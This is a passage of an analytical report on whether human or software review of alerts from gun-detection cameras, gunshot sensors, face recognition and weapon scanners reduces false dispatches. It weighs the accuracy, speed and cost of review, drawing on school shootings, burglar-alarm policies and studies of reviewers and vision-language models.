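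Time pressure had a small effect overall, but sensitivity was lower with time targets of 4 and 2 seconds than with 10. At 2 seconds, the students correctly identified only 58 percent of the pairs that showed different people, although each student saw only three such pairs per block. They worked at about the same speed with targets of 6, 8 and 10 seconds, so they seem to have wanted no more than about 6 seconds for this task. Their accuracy on pairs of different people also fell as the task went on, from 74 percent in the first block to 53 percent in the last, averaged over both orders of time targets.

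These two experiments suggest that three to five seconds is probably enough time to judge an easy picture but risky for a difficult one. Airport screeners often spend about that long on an X-ray image when checkpoints are busy. Neither experiment used professionals or camera footage, which can be much worse than the photographs the students saw. Much shorter deadlines can also bring out racial bias, as in Payne's experiment with a half-second deadline.

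Time pressure may also make people rely more on the software. Rieger and colleagues gave participants automated advice in half the trials and found no sign of this effect, but they point out that several earlier experiments with much tighter deadlines did find it. Their participants had little reason to rely on the software, which was right 85 percent of the time, slightly less often than they were without it. Hua and colleagues simulated a face-recognition system that was more accurate than its users, and reported that time pressure did increase reliance.

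### Ten shots in 17 seconds

The shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025 shows how little time a review may have. The 17-year-old attacker entered the cafeteria during lunch and fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Maury County Source's *New Details Emerge One Year After Antioch High School Shooting*. He killed one student and then himself.

The detector raised no alert, and Omnilert and the school district disagree about why. In a statement printed in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert says the district had installed its software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that only one of those was in the cafeteria, pointing at a different part of the room. The district says the attacker was too far from the cameras. A camera with more detail might have caught the gun if the district is right, but by Omnilert's account the software needed a camera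 covering the attacker's part of the room. Antonyous Henin, a student the attacker shot in the arm, is suing Omnilert.

Suppose a camera had seen the gun just as the attacker fired the first shot, and that he fired at even intervals. A reviewer who took 5 seconds to confirm the alert would have finished after the third shot, and one who took 15 seconds would have finished after the eighth. In both cases, police from outside would have come too late, and locking doors would have done little for the students already in the cafeteria with him. A warning might have helped some of them, but only if it reached them almost at once.

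Omnilert believes the attacker kept his gun hidden until he started shooting. If so, faster review could not have given any warning before the first shot. If he had instead carried the gun openly down a hallway for a minute before shooting, a reviewer who took 5 seconds would have given 55 seconds' warning, and one who took 15 seconds would have given 45.

After the shooting, Omnilert's software did flag guns that police officers had drawn, including on the cafeteria camera. The company cites this as proof that the system worked. Such detections also mean that reviewers may receive a burst of alerts during an attack, all showing real guns, and have seconds to work out which of the people holding them are police.

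### Locking doors and waiting for police

A confirmed alert can lock doors within seconds, but police need minutes to arrive. Blair, Nichols and colleagues report in *Civilian Response to Active Shooter Events* that police take an average of 3 minutes to arrive and several more to find and stop the attacker. The NCJA, a criminal justice association, gives the same average in a news summary but cautions that the records are incomplete.

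The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2020) examined 41 school attacks, some of them with knives. Of these, 44 percent ended within one minute, 68 percent within two and 83 percent within five. Police arriving from off campus did not end any of them. If a review took one to two minutes, as at Kenwood, and began when the attack did, about half to two thirds of these attacks would have ended before the reviewer decided.

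Officers were already on duty at the school during 20 of the attacks. They reached the scene within a minute in 12 of those and ended five. A few seconds matter more when the alert goes to an officer down the hall than when it goes to a police station across town.

Even a slow review could be quicker than waiting for somebody to call. The U.S. Secret Service could establish how long outside police took to learn of the attack in 37 cases. It was more than a minute in 21 of them, and more than five minutes in nine of those 21. An alert that a reviewer confirmed after 30 seconds would have been faster in most of these cases, if the attacker used a gun and a camera could see it.

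Police arrival matters more in other settings. The City of Madison's *2000-2024 Active Attack Data* (2025) covers 597 attacks in businesses, schools and other places, and 58 percent ended before police arrived. Getting police there five seconds sooner would seldom have made a difference in those attacks, but it might have in the other 42 percent.

It is hard to say how many people five seconds would save. *Patrol Response Challenge* (2008), an article in a police magazine, drew on 65 school and workplace shootings and estimated that attackers shot one person every 15 seconds for 3 to 4 minutes. At that rate, each five-second delay would mean one more person shot in every three attacks. But the estimate implies 12 to 16 people shot per attack. In the data from the City of Madison, the average number of people killed or wounded per attack is about 7 and the median is 4, and the 41 school attacks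 harmed 98 people in total. One person every 15 seconds is probably too high for a typical attack, though some attacks are much worse.

### Are five more seconds worth it?

The X-ray experiment allows a rough comparison if we assume that cutting the time limit from 10 seconds to 5 would affect the very good reviewer as much as it affected Rieger's novices. The cut lowered the novices' sensitivity by 0.85 and made their criterion stricter by 0.20.

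| | Real guns confirmed | False dispatches per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second limit | 95% | 20 |
| 5-second limit | 85% | 34 |

Let B be the number of seconds of shooting that the faster reviewer's response would prevent when it comes. The slower reviewer's response would prevent 5 seconds less, but it would come more often. If harm builds up steadily, the slower reviewer prevents more of it when

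0.95 × (B − 5) > 0.85 × B

This is true when B is more than about 48 seconds. That figure would be lower if the calculation included the 14 extra false dispatches, as the break-even rule for review does.

For a lockdown that starts at the first shot, the faster reviewer does better if the attack lasts less than about 53 seconds, as up to 44 percent of the attacks in the Secret Service's study did. The slower reviewer does better in longer attacks, where there is more harm to prevent. This assumes that a lockdown protects everyone as soon as the reviewer confirms the alert, which overstates the protection because people have to get behind the locked doors first.

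For police, B is how much longer the attacker would have kept shooting if police hadn't come. It is zero in attacks that end before police arrive, and nobody can observe it in the others. An attacker who is still shooting after several minutes might well have continued for another 48 seconds, so the case for taking 10 seconds is stronger for police than for a lockdown.

These results depend heavily on how much a deadline harms accuracy. It might do less harm to the very good reviewer, who has a box to look at and more experience than a novice. If it did half as much, the hit rate would fall only to 91 percent, and the slower review would be better only if the response prevented about two minutes of shooting or more.

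The calculation also assumes that reviewers are more accurate when they look longer. If they have only a blurry still to examine, the extra five seconds would mostly delay the response.

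## Has human verification reduced false alarms in practice, and at what cost?

A proper field test of reviewers would have a police department answer some of a detector's alerts unchecked and the rest only after review, then compare the two groups. Nobody seems to have done this with gun-detection cameras. For burglar alarms, several cities at least have counts from before and after they required a check. The records on gunshot sensors, face recognition and walk-through scanners are weaker evidence because they cover only periods when people were already checking the alerts.

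### Burglar alarms

When a monitored burglar alarm goes off, an operator at a central station phones the building. If nobody answers with the right code, the operator traditionally asks the police to go and look. In the United States, 94 to 99 percent of those visits are to false alarms, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020).

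Salt Lake City changed this in December 2000 with a policy called verified response. Police now go to a burglar alarm only after someone, usually a private guard, has found signs of a break-in. The guard's company typically charges $35 a visit. The response times below are for the most urgent calls of all kinds, from dispatch to arrival.

| Year | Police responses to alarms | Valid alarms among them | Burglaries in the city | Response time (min:sec) |
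|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 | 2,244 | 9:02 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 2,169 | 12:04 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 2,209 | 11:12 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 2,512 | 5:32 |
| 2003 | 658 | 8 | 2,350 | 4:05 |

Police responses fell by 90 percent in a year, but the share of alarms that were valid did not rise. It was about 0.7 percent in 2000 and 0.6 percent in 2001. Guards would have produced much the same figures by dismissing nine in ten alarms at random.

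The most likely explanation is how the department counts alarms. Once a guard finds a broken window, police treat the case as an urgent call, so they may log it as a burglary in progress instead of an alarm. The remaining alarms were mostly false panic, robbery and duress alarms. If police do log cases this way, the table leaves out the burglaries that guards found. It also doesn't show how many they missed.

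A police department that refuses to answer unverified alarms will naturally answer fewer alarms, so the effect on burglary is a better test of the policy. Burglaries rose 16 percent between 2000 and 2002 and then fell. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of other cities that had similar figures before the change but never adopted the policy. In that comparison, the policy was associated with 26 percent fewer burglaries and 87 percent fewer police responses to alarms.

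The researchers write that "we do not claim causation", and their caution is justified. Few cities had kept records long enough to serve as comparisons, and the researchers had to estimate some missing years. Salt Lake City also introduced steeper fines for false alarms at the same time as the policy. The study is decent evidence that the policy didn't cause a lasting surge in burglaries, but much weaker evidence that it prevented any.

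Response times to urgent calls halved, but only in the second year, well after the false alarms had gone. Blackstone and colleagues think the department needed time to adapt. New highway lanes may also have helped, though the city had fewer patrol officers, which should have slowed responses. In its award submission, published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing (2001), the department claimed that response times fell from five minutes to three within nine months. That doesn't match the later figures, perhaps because the department defined urgent calls differently.

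Results elsewhere vary widely. False alarms reaching the police fell 97 percent over two years in Milwaukee and 89 percent in Burien, Washington, but only 8 percent in Aurora, Colorado, and 7 percent in nearby Broomfield. A Broomfield official told the researchers that the city rarely fines anyone and lets officers answer alarms when they aren't busy, so alarm owners there had little reason to pay a guard. In Sandy Springs, Georgia, alarm calls dropped from just under 200 a week to 32, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Verification rule cuts down on false calls in Sandy Springs*, but that figure covers only the first 60 days.

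Seattle first tried a weaker check, enhanced call verification. From 2004, alarm companies had to phone a second number before asking for police. An alarm industry leader told Security Magazine that he had seen this cut unnecessary dispatches by as much as 80 percent. Yet fewer than 4 percent of about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023 led to an arrest or a crime report, according to a police letter published by KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. An owner who answers can explain that the cleaner tripped a sensor, but if nobody answers, the operator has no new evidence. Since October 2024, Seattle's police have required supporting evidence, such as video or an eyewitness.

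The main reason to be careful about applying these results to gun alerts is that a guard walks around the building and sees things the motion sensor could not, whereas someone reviewing a gun alert mostly looks at the same image that triggered the alert. Guards also typically take 6 to 15 minutes to arrive, which is far too slow for a shooting. Stan Martin, who speaks for the alarm industry, warned in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that owners might check their own alarms to avoid a fine and walk in on a burglar. Sending an assistant principal to check on a possible gunman would be much more dangerous.

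Verification saved money in Salt Lake City. Police put their cost at $60 a response in 1999, so 8,541 fewer responses would save about $512,000 a year. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reports an estimate of $508,000. If a guard had gone to each of those alarms at $35, owners would have paid about $299,000. The policy therefore had guards do the work and alarm owners pay for it, at a lower cost than police responses.

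### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that listens for gunfire in city streets. Software flags a possible gunshot and works out its location from when the sound reached each microphone. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and the number of microphones that picked it up, and decides whether to alert the police. The company designed this review to take less than a minute. In New York in June 2023, police received alerts an average of 43 seconds after the sound.

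Most of what the sensors detect never reaches the police, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, so review presumably prevents many false dispatches. The audit doesn't give a number, though, and it measures precision only among the alerts that reviewers had approved.

Police seldom found evidence of a shooting when they answered those alerts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counted 50,176 alerts over 17 months. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome. In New York, police answered 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 shootings, or 13 percent. The share ranged from 8 to 20 percent in the other months auditors sampled.

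ShotSpotter's owner, SoundThinking, replied that the New York auditors were using the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. New York's police also objected that a shooting may be confirmed after the first officers have left. Missing evidence doesn't prove a false alarm, since someone can fire into the air and drive off before anybody sees them.

This objection matters a great deal because police could not determine whether 771 of the 940 New York alerts were gunfire. They ruled out gunfire in only 47. Precision could therefore have been anywhere from 13 percent, if none of the 771 was a shooting, to 95 percent, if all of them were. The company has claimed 97 percent accuracy, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). One would expect a figure that high if only the alerts that somebody had shown to be wrong were counted as errors.

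Emergency calls don't reliably show whether unconfirmed alerts were false alarms either. The Chicago report cites Brookings Institution research that found only 12.4 percent of shootings in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. That would explain why so many alerts go unconfirmed, but the researchers counted shootings using ShotSpotter's own data. If many of those alerts were fireworks, people had no reason to call. In New York, 73 percent of confirmed shootings had a 911 call, but that figure is probably too high because a 911 call was one of the ways to confirm a shooting.

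#### A contract that ignores false alarms

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to score at least 90 percent on this formula:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms raise the score because they count as alerts sent. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78 percent. If its reviewers had also approved 165 car backfires, the score would have been 270 out of 300, or 90 percent, with no more shootings detected. There's no sign that they did this, but the contract gives the company a reason to prefer a lenient standard for approving alerts.

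The same records include a count of real threats that were dismissed, which gun-detection companies don't publish. In Manhattan in 2022, the sensors picked up 57 shootings that a reviewer or the software dismissed as harmless. ShotSpotter sent police 1,518 alerts there that year. If 8 to 20 percent of those were confirmable shootings, as in the months the auditors sampled across the city, then between a sixth and a third of the confirmable shootings that the sensors picked up never led to an alert. This is a rough estimate, and software made some of the errors, but it is far above the 5 percent that the very good reviewer in the worked example gets wrong.

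New York's officers spent 426.9 hours in June 2023 on alerts they could not confirm, or twice that if they went in pairs. At an assumed $75 an hour for pay and benefits, that is about $380,000 to $770,000 a year. The service itself costs far more, at $22 million for a three-year renewal, or about $7.3 million a year. With an alert, police reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. The police argue that the gain is larger than this because witnesses may wait before calling.

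Alerts also affect people on the street, which officer hours don't measure. The Chicago investigators found that some officers had begun to treat people differently in areas with frequent alerts. In some reports of street stops, officers cited the general volume of alerts nearby instead of a particular one, so an unconfirmed alert can count against someone who wasn't there when it sounded.

### Face recognition in London

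London's Metropolitan Police use cameras and software to compare passing faces with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software finds a match, an officer compares the camera image with the watchlist photo and decides whether to approach the person.

The Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces last year and made more than 1,100 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The force reported 12 false alerts for the year in its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. If each arrest came from a separate alert, no more than about 1 percent of alerts were false. When the software is already that accurate, an officer's check can do little to improve precision. Catching all 12 errors would have spared only 12 people a conversation with the police.

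These counts don't show how many errors the officers caught. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that nobody was arrested because of a false alert in the year to September 2025, but police can stop and question people without arresting them. The counts also leave out wanted people whom officers looked at and wrongly let pass.

Eight of the ten false alerts in that earlier year involved Black people. The force said this imbalance was not statistically significant in such a small sample. Whether it was significant depends on the proportion of Black people among those the system might have flagged. If half were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5 percent of the time. If a third were, the chance would be about 0.3 percent.

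A trial at London railway stations shows that precision can be much lower in a different place, even when the false alert rate is similar. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in six months and got one alert, which was false. The Metropolitan Police had a slightly higher false alert rate, about one in 350,000 faces, but also made an arrest for roughly every 3,800 faces. The railway trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time.

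Britain's data protection regulator has found gaps in how officers are trained for this check. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police do not refresh officers' training in live face recognition or officially record who has completed it.

### Walk-through scanners

The Evolv scanners in Baltimore's city high schools raise about 4,200 alerts each morning, nearly all of them for things like laptops and drink cans, and staff have to check the bag each time. Across 27 schools, that is about 156 checks per school before classes start. If a check takes 30 seconds, the checks take 78 minutes of staff time per school every morning, or about 6,300 hours citywide over a school year. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is roughly $190,000 a year.

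Opening a bag is an excellent way to correct a false alarm without involving the police, because the person sees a laptop where the scanner sensed only metal. But the student still has to be searched before anyone can correct the error. The scanners add 4,200 bag checks each morning compared with having no scanners, but spare about 9,800 students a check compared with searching everyone.

The school system spent more than $5 million on the scanners, about $185,000 a school. They found no weapons last school year and one BB gun in the current one, CBS News reports. The school system's chief of staff, Allison Perkins-Cohen, said they seem to work as a deterrent. That is possible, but the count can't show it, because scanners would also find nothing in a school where nobody would have brought a weapon anyway.

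The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, took action against the scanner company Evolv in November 2024, and the company settled. The commission alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed to detect weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Staff who check flagged bags can clear these false alarms but can't catch weapons the scanner missed, so finding no weapons in those checks doesn't show that none got through.

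### What a reviewer costs

The Banner reports that Baltimore County's school district has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, or about $867,000 a year. That is about $91 a year for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted. It is unclear whether the price includes the $560,000 a year that the county budgets for monitoring. If it does, about two thirds of the cost is for checking alerts and the rest is for software.

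A district could have its own staff do the check, but keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes about five employees. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them after vacation, sickness and training. At an assumed $70,000 each with benefits, five employees would cost $350,000 a year.

Most of that money would pay for staff to wait for alerts. If a dozen alerts a day each took two minutes, the person on duty would spend 24 minutes out of every 24 hours reviewing, at about $80 an alert. If ten such districts shared the post, the cost would fall to about $8 an alert, which is the strongest financial argument for a vendor's operations center. A district could also save money by covering only school hours, but the Kenwood and Parkville alerts both came after classes, when nobody would have been on duty.

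### What a false dispatch costs

Police usually send two officers to a burglar alarm for about 20 minutes, which cost between $75 and $160 in 2016, according to Blackstone and colleagues. A reported gun at a school brings many more officers. If the eight officers at Kenwood each spent an hour on the call at $75 an hour, the police response cost $600.

A lockdown during classes costs much more than that. If a school spends $17,000 a year on each student for about 1,170 hours of school, an hour-long lockdown of 1,000 students takes up roughly $14,500 of that spending. These figures are illustrative, and the school would pay its teachers anyway, but the students lose an hour of class.

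The people police detain suffer the worst harm, and nobody can reliably put a dollar value on it. A month after the Kenwood incident, Taki Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had handcuffed him, his grandfather told The Banner. His grandmother, whose first child died of a shotgun wound, could not talk about the incident without crying. A payout in the students' lawsuit could add to the county's costs.

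People may find such harm easier to accept when it happens to someone else. For *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about software that screens air passengers for possible terrorists and serious criminals. On average, respondents would accept a system that wrongly flagged 14.7 percent of passengers. The researchers suggest this may reflect Finns' high trust in the authorities, but they also question how well people can weigh privacy harms to others.

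### When does review save money?

If each false dispatch costs $600 in police time alone, a reviewer who costs $350,000 a year pays for itself by preventing about 580 of them a year. If each one also caused an hour's lockdown, preventing 23 would be enough. Baltimore County's staff see about 4,400 alerts a year, if the students' lawyer is right that they get about a dozen a day. Sending police to all of them would cost about $2.6 million a year even without lockdowns, so review is much cheaper.

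That comparison assumes the detector is already running. Salt Lake City's police could not switch off thousands of privately owned burglar alarms, so every false alarm a guard intercepted saved them a response. A school district, by contrast, chooses to buy the detector that produces its false alarms. Compared with having no detector, review saves the district nothing, and the whole contract is an added cost that the district has to justify by the guns the detector finds.

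If fewer than 1 percent of Baltimore County's 4,400 alerts required the police, the district pays at least $20,000 for each one that did. That might be cheap if even one of those alerts prevented a shooting, but the published totals don't show how they turned out.

Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school district in Seminole County, Florida, pays $250,000 for ZeroEyes' service, whose analysts mistook the clarinet for a rifle. Officials would not say whether the service had ever stopped a real threat, and gave no figures on how many alerts proved legitimate. Jacobs also reports that several states have passed purchasing rules that effectively make ZeroEyes the only approved vendor, so the company has less reason to publish results that buyers could compare.

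When screening software flags an air passenger, EU rules require a person to check the match before the authorities act on it. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that software with 99.9 percent accuracy would flag 500,000 innocent passengers a year. They warn that the human check may miss some false positives, but the law keeps the figures secret, so passengers cannot find out how many.

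## Which ways of arranging review work better?

The simplest change is to add a second reviewer. The effect depends on whether police respond when either reviewer confirms an alert or only when both do. The table shows the results of each rule for two reviewers who, like the very good reviewer in the worked example, each confirm 95 percent of guns and 2 percent of harmless objects. In the last two rows, the reviewers share half their errors, so when one gets an alert wrong, the other has a 50 percent chance of getting it wrong too.

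| Of 1,000 alerts, 2 of them real | Guns leading to dispatch | False dispatches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.90 | 20 | 9% |
| Either may confirm, independent errors | 2.00 | 40 | 5% |
| Both must confirm, independent errors | 1.81 | 0.4 | 82% |
| Either may confirm, half the errors shared | 1.95 | 30 | 6% |
| Both must confirm, half the errors shared | 1.85 | 10 | 16% |

Requiring two reviewers to confirm each alert works very well if their errors are independent, though police then miss about one gun in ten. If the reviewers share half their errors, much of the benefit disappears.

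A single reviewer could also cut false dispatches by demanding more evidence. Under the bell-curve model, a reviewer who allowed only 0.4 false dispatches would confirm 64 percent of guns, compared with 90 percent for the independent pair. The gap is much smaller for the pair with shared errors, which confirms 92.5 percent. A single reviewer who allowed 10 false dispatches would confirm 91.5 percent, so the district would be paying a second person to catch one more gun in every 100.

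### Why two readers make the same mistakes

Two people looking at the same blurry still tend to misjudge the same objects. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an earlier finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, a second searcher tends to miss it too. Each reviewer may also try less hard because somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing.

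*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments that tested for social loafing in 117 people. Participants searched 320 images resembling mammograms for a letter E among similar Fs, and only a tenth of the images contained an E. The images stayed blurred except where a participant moved the mouse, so Cymek could record how long each person looked and how much of each image they viewed. Some people worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The second inspector could see the first one's marks in only one of the experiments.

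| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Marks shown: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Marks shown: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks shown: false alarms | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

When the marks were hidden, nobody put in less effort, and pairs found far more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms (3.0 against 1.6). When the marks were shown, second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors may have come from first inspectors trying harder because a colleague would see their work.

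The pairs found more because Cymek counted a target if either person marked it, so these results are weak evidence about a rule that requires both to confirm. The second inspectors' partner was also a script, which marked every target correctly until the last quarter and then marked nothing. These inspectors never had to overrule a colleague's false alarm, which would be the main job of a second person reviewing gun alerts.

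A very reliable first reviewer may make loafing more likely. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker had been highly reliable, but not when that checker had been less reliable. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer is an easy precaution for gun alerts, because both can look at the same time without adding much delay. The evidence for it is modest, since pairs in Cymek's experiments did about equally well with the marks hidden or shown.

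Breast screening in Victoria, Australia, uses two readers and calls in a third when they disagree. With this arrangement, three independent reviewers, each as accurate as the one in the worked example, would on average confirm 1.99 of the 2 guns and send police to about one harmless scene. The third would review only about 39 of the 1,000 alerts. A district should expect worse results than these, because a third person who sees the same picture will make some of the same errors as the first two.

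### Do inserted tests keep reviewers alert?

Staged alerts can measure reviewers' performance, and might also improve it by making guns seem less rare. Chen and Howe compared this second use with double reading, in which two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other arrangement, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to test images that always contained a target. The test images raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and searchers received feedback on the test images.

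In a first experiment, where the targets were letters, people searching with the tests probably found more targets but also raised more false alarms. In a second, where fuzzy discs stood in for tumors, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but each experiment had only seven pairs of searchers, mostly students. They also cite two studies where short bursts of images rich in targets did improve sensitivity, one of baggage screeners and one of laboratory staff who examine cells for cancer, so the question isn't settled.

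A district that receives a dozen alerts a day would need to add nine or ten staged gun alerts a day for guns to appear in 44 percent of alerts. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 20 minutes of staff time. False alarms could be a bigger problem. If they tripled, as in the second experiment, the very good reviewer's false dispatches would rise from 20 to 60 per 1,000 alerts. Staged alerts showing harmless objects might limit the rise, but Chen and Howe's tests all contained targets. A few tests a week would be too few to change how reviewers decide, but would still measure their accuracy.

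Watching the reviewers has a smaller effect. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Miyazaki (2015) had 100 students look for tools among other objects, once with two cameras filming them and once without. When 2 percent of the pictures contained a tool, filming cut misses from 33.4 to 30.7 percent. It made the students slightly more willing to report a tool but did not significantly change how well they could tell pictures with a tool from pictures without one.

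Staged alerts can also show reviewers which guns they missed, something real alerts rarely do. Rotating staff between alerts and other work may help a busy monitoring center, but it does little for a safety officer who sees one alert every 40 minutes.

### Helping reviewers judge for themselves

A company could show the reviewer the clip before the detector's box and score, and ask what the person in it is holding. This should reduce deference to the software, but probably not by much. An effect as large as that of the random labels in the face-matching experiment would add only about 6 false dispatches per 1,000 alerts. The reviewer would also need time to find the object unaided. Even then, the reviewer would know that software had flagged each clip, unless the company mixed in unflagged ones.

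Showing reviewers more evidence, such as a second camera view or a few more seconds of video, should help more than changing the viewing order or having a second person look at the same still. More evidence might have prevented the lockdown at Lawton Chiles. A vendor could measure the benefit by giving reviewers the same recorded alerts with and without the extra footage.

Reviewers could also answer "uncertain", which would send an adult at the school to look. Suppose the very good reviewer sends police only when nearly certain, wrongly confirming one harmless alert in 1,000, and calls another 4.9 percent of harmless alerts uncertain. The bell-curve model gives these results:

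| Of 1,000 alerts | Police | Local adult | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 1.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Harmless objects | 1 | 49 | 948 |

False police dispatches fall from 20 to 1, and the reviewer cancels fewer alerts about real guns than before. However, a quarter of the real-gun alerts now go first to a teacher or an administrator. The local check should therefore begin at a distance, with another camera or a phone call to the nearest classroom. The analysts could have learned from a call to Lawton Chiles that students had dressed up that day.

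### Can software do the second check?

Software can check an alert in seconds and without fatigue. The simplest check requires the detector to find the object in several frames. In Dumitru and Spînu's tests on video, this removed nearly all false fire alarms. Filters that work on a single frame did much worse. On still pictures, rules about color, size and score cut false alarms from 19.4 to 8.9 percent, but also cut the share of fires and smoke detected from 89.7 to 53.6 percent.

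A newer approach is to send the flagged frames to a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer written questions about pictures. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026) describes using such a model to check a weapon detector's alerts, but it measures only the detector's performance. In *VESSI* (2026), Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues asked four models whether frames from surveillance videos showed a particular crime, such as a robbery or a shooting. They then labeled 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by hand to see how often each model was right. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

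| Model | Frames without the crime that it flagged | Frames with the crime that it flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.4% | 25% | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | 41% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 55% | 78% | 0.66 |
| InstructBLIP | 82% | 95% | 0.70 |

The four models' false-positive rates range from 6 to 82 percent, mainly because some answer "yes" more readily than others. All four are almost equally poor at telling crimes from ordinary scenes.

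These models are small, several are well behind current ones, and they were given only one frame at a time. Larger models given several frames should do better. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) tested a more recent model, Qwen3.6-Plus, on five frames from each of 169 staged shop clips. The model flagged 6 of 83 harmless clips (7 percent) and missed 35 of 86 thefts. Yagersew, who developed the system, attributes the misses to thefts that happened between the five frames and expects better results in live use.

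If a gun check had the same error rates, the 1,000 alerts in the worked example would lead to 72 false dispatches and 1.2 real ones. Raising the detector's threshold to give the same 72 false dispatches would catch 1.6 guns, so the vendor would do better without the extra model. A person hiding something under a jacket is probably harder to spot than a drawn gun, and a company's own tests might give different results.

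The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the test footage. On ordinary videos with no crime in them, Qwen2.5-VL flagged only about 0.07 percent of frames, roughly a ninetieth of its rate on the harmless frames from crime videos. The rate from crime videos is the better guide to how a second check would perform, because that check sees only scenes the detector has flagged.

Yagersew's system treats "uncertain" as a reason to raise an alert, while Cavasin and colleagues counted it as a "no". With one wording of the question, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for about 80 percent of frames and detected only 17 percent of the frames that showed the crime. An "uncertain" answer, from software or a person, is useful only if somebody follows it up.

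### Will the second model repeat the detector's errors?

A vision-language model might recognize a clarinet that the detector mistakes for a rifle in every frame, but it can also make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), a Gemini model described a lamp as a second gun.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which several checks must all accept an answer, and the checks are much more likely to accept some errors than others. Suppose every check always accepts the same tenth of the detector's false alarms and has a 20 percent chance of accepting each of the rest. One check leaves 28 percent of the false alarms, two leave 14 percent and three leave 11 percent. Adding more checks never brings the figure below 10 percent.

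Having a model check its own work is especially risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The models accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient and some errors more convincing.

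Two studies seem to disagree on whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, especially if both are accurate or come from the same company. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when three leading models checked research and coding work, only 16 to 21 percent of their errors overlapped on average.

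The two studies measured different things. When the only possible answers are "gun" and "no gun", two models that are both wrong must agree, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong on the same picture. The second study measured that overlap, and its result is more encouraging, but its models weren't looking at camera footage. A vendor could measure the overlap for its own product by running the proposed second model on the false alarms its detector has already raised, of which Baltimore County alone should have thousands.

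### Who hears about an alert, and when

Reviewers at Kenwood correctly cancelled the alert, but it still led to a dispatch. The changes below are meant to prevent this. They are based on the incident and on common sense, because nobody seems to have tested them experimentally.

A district could hold back all notices until a reviewer has decided. Principals would lose a few seconds of warning when a gun is real, but they couldn't act on images the reviewer had rejected because they would never receive them. The district could also allow only one named person on each shift to send police based on an alert. Anyone who sees a gun in person should still call 911, but anyone who doubts a cancellation would phone that person instead of an officer. This concentrates the risk of missing a real gun in one person, which is a reason to choose and test that person carefully.

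If notices must go out early, a cancellation should change the original alert rather than arrive as a separate message. If the link in the Kenwood principal's text message had opened a page headed "cancelled", with the name of the official responsible, she would almost certainly have seen the cancellation. Software cannot recall a screenshot, such as the one the students allege she sent, but it can print the time and "not yet verified" across every picture. Police dispatchers also need a way to check an alert's status before they send officers.

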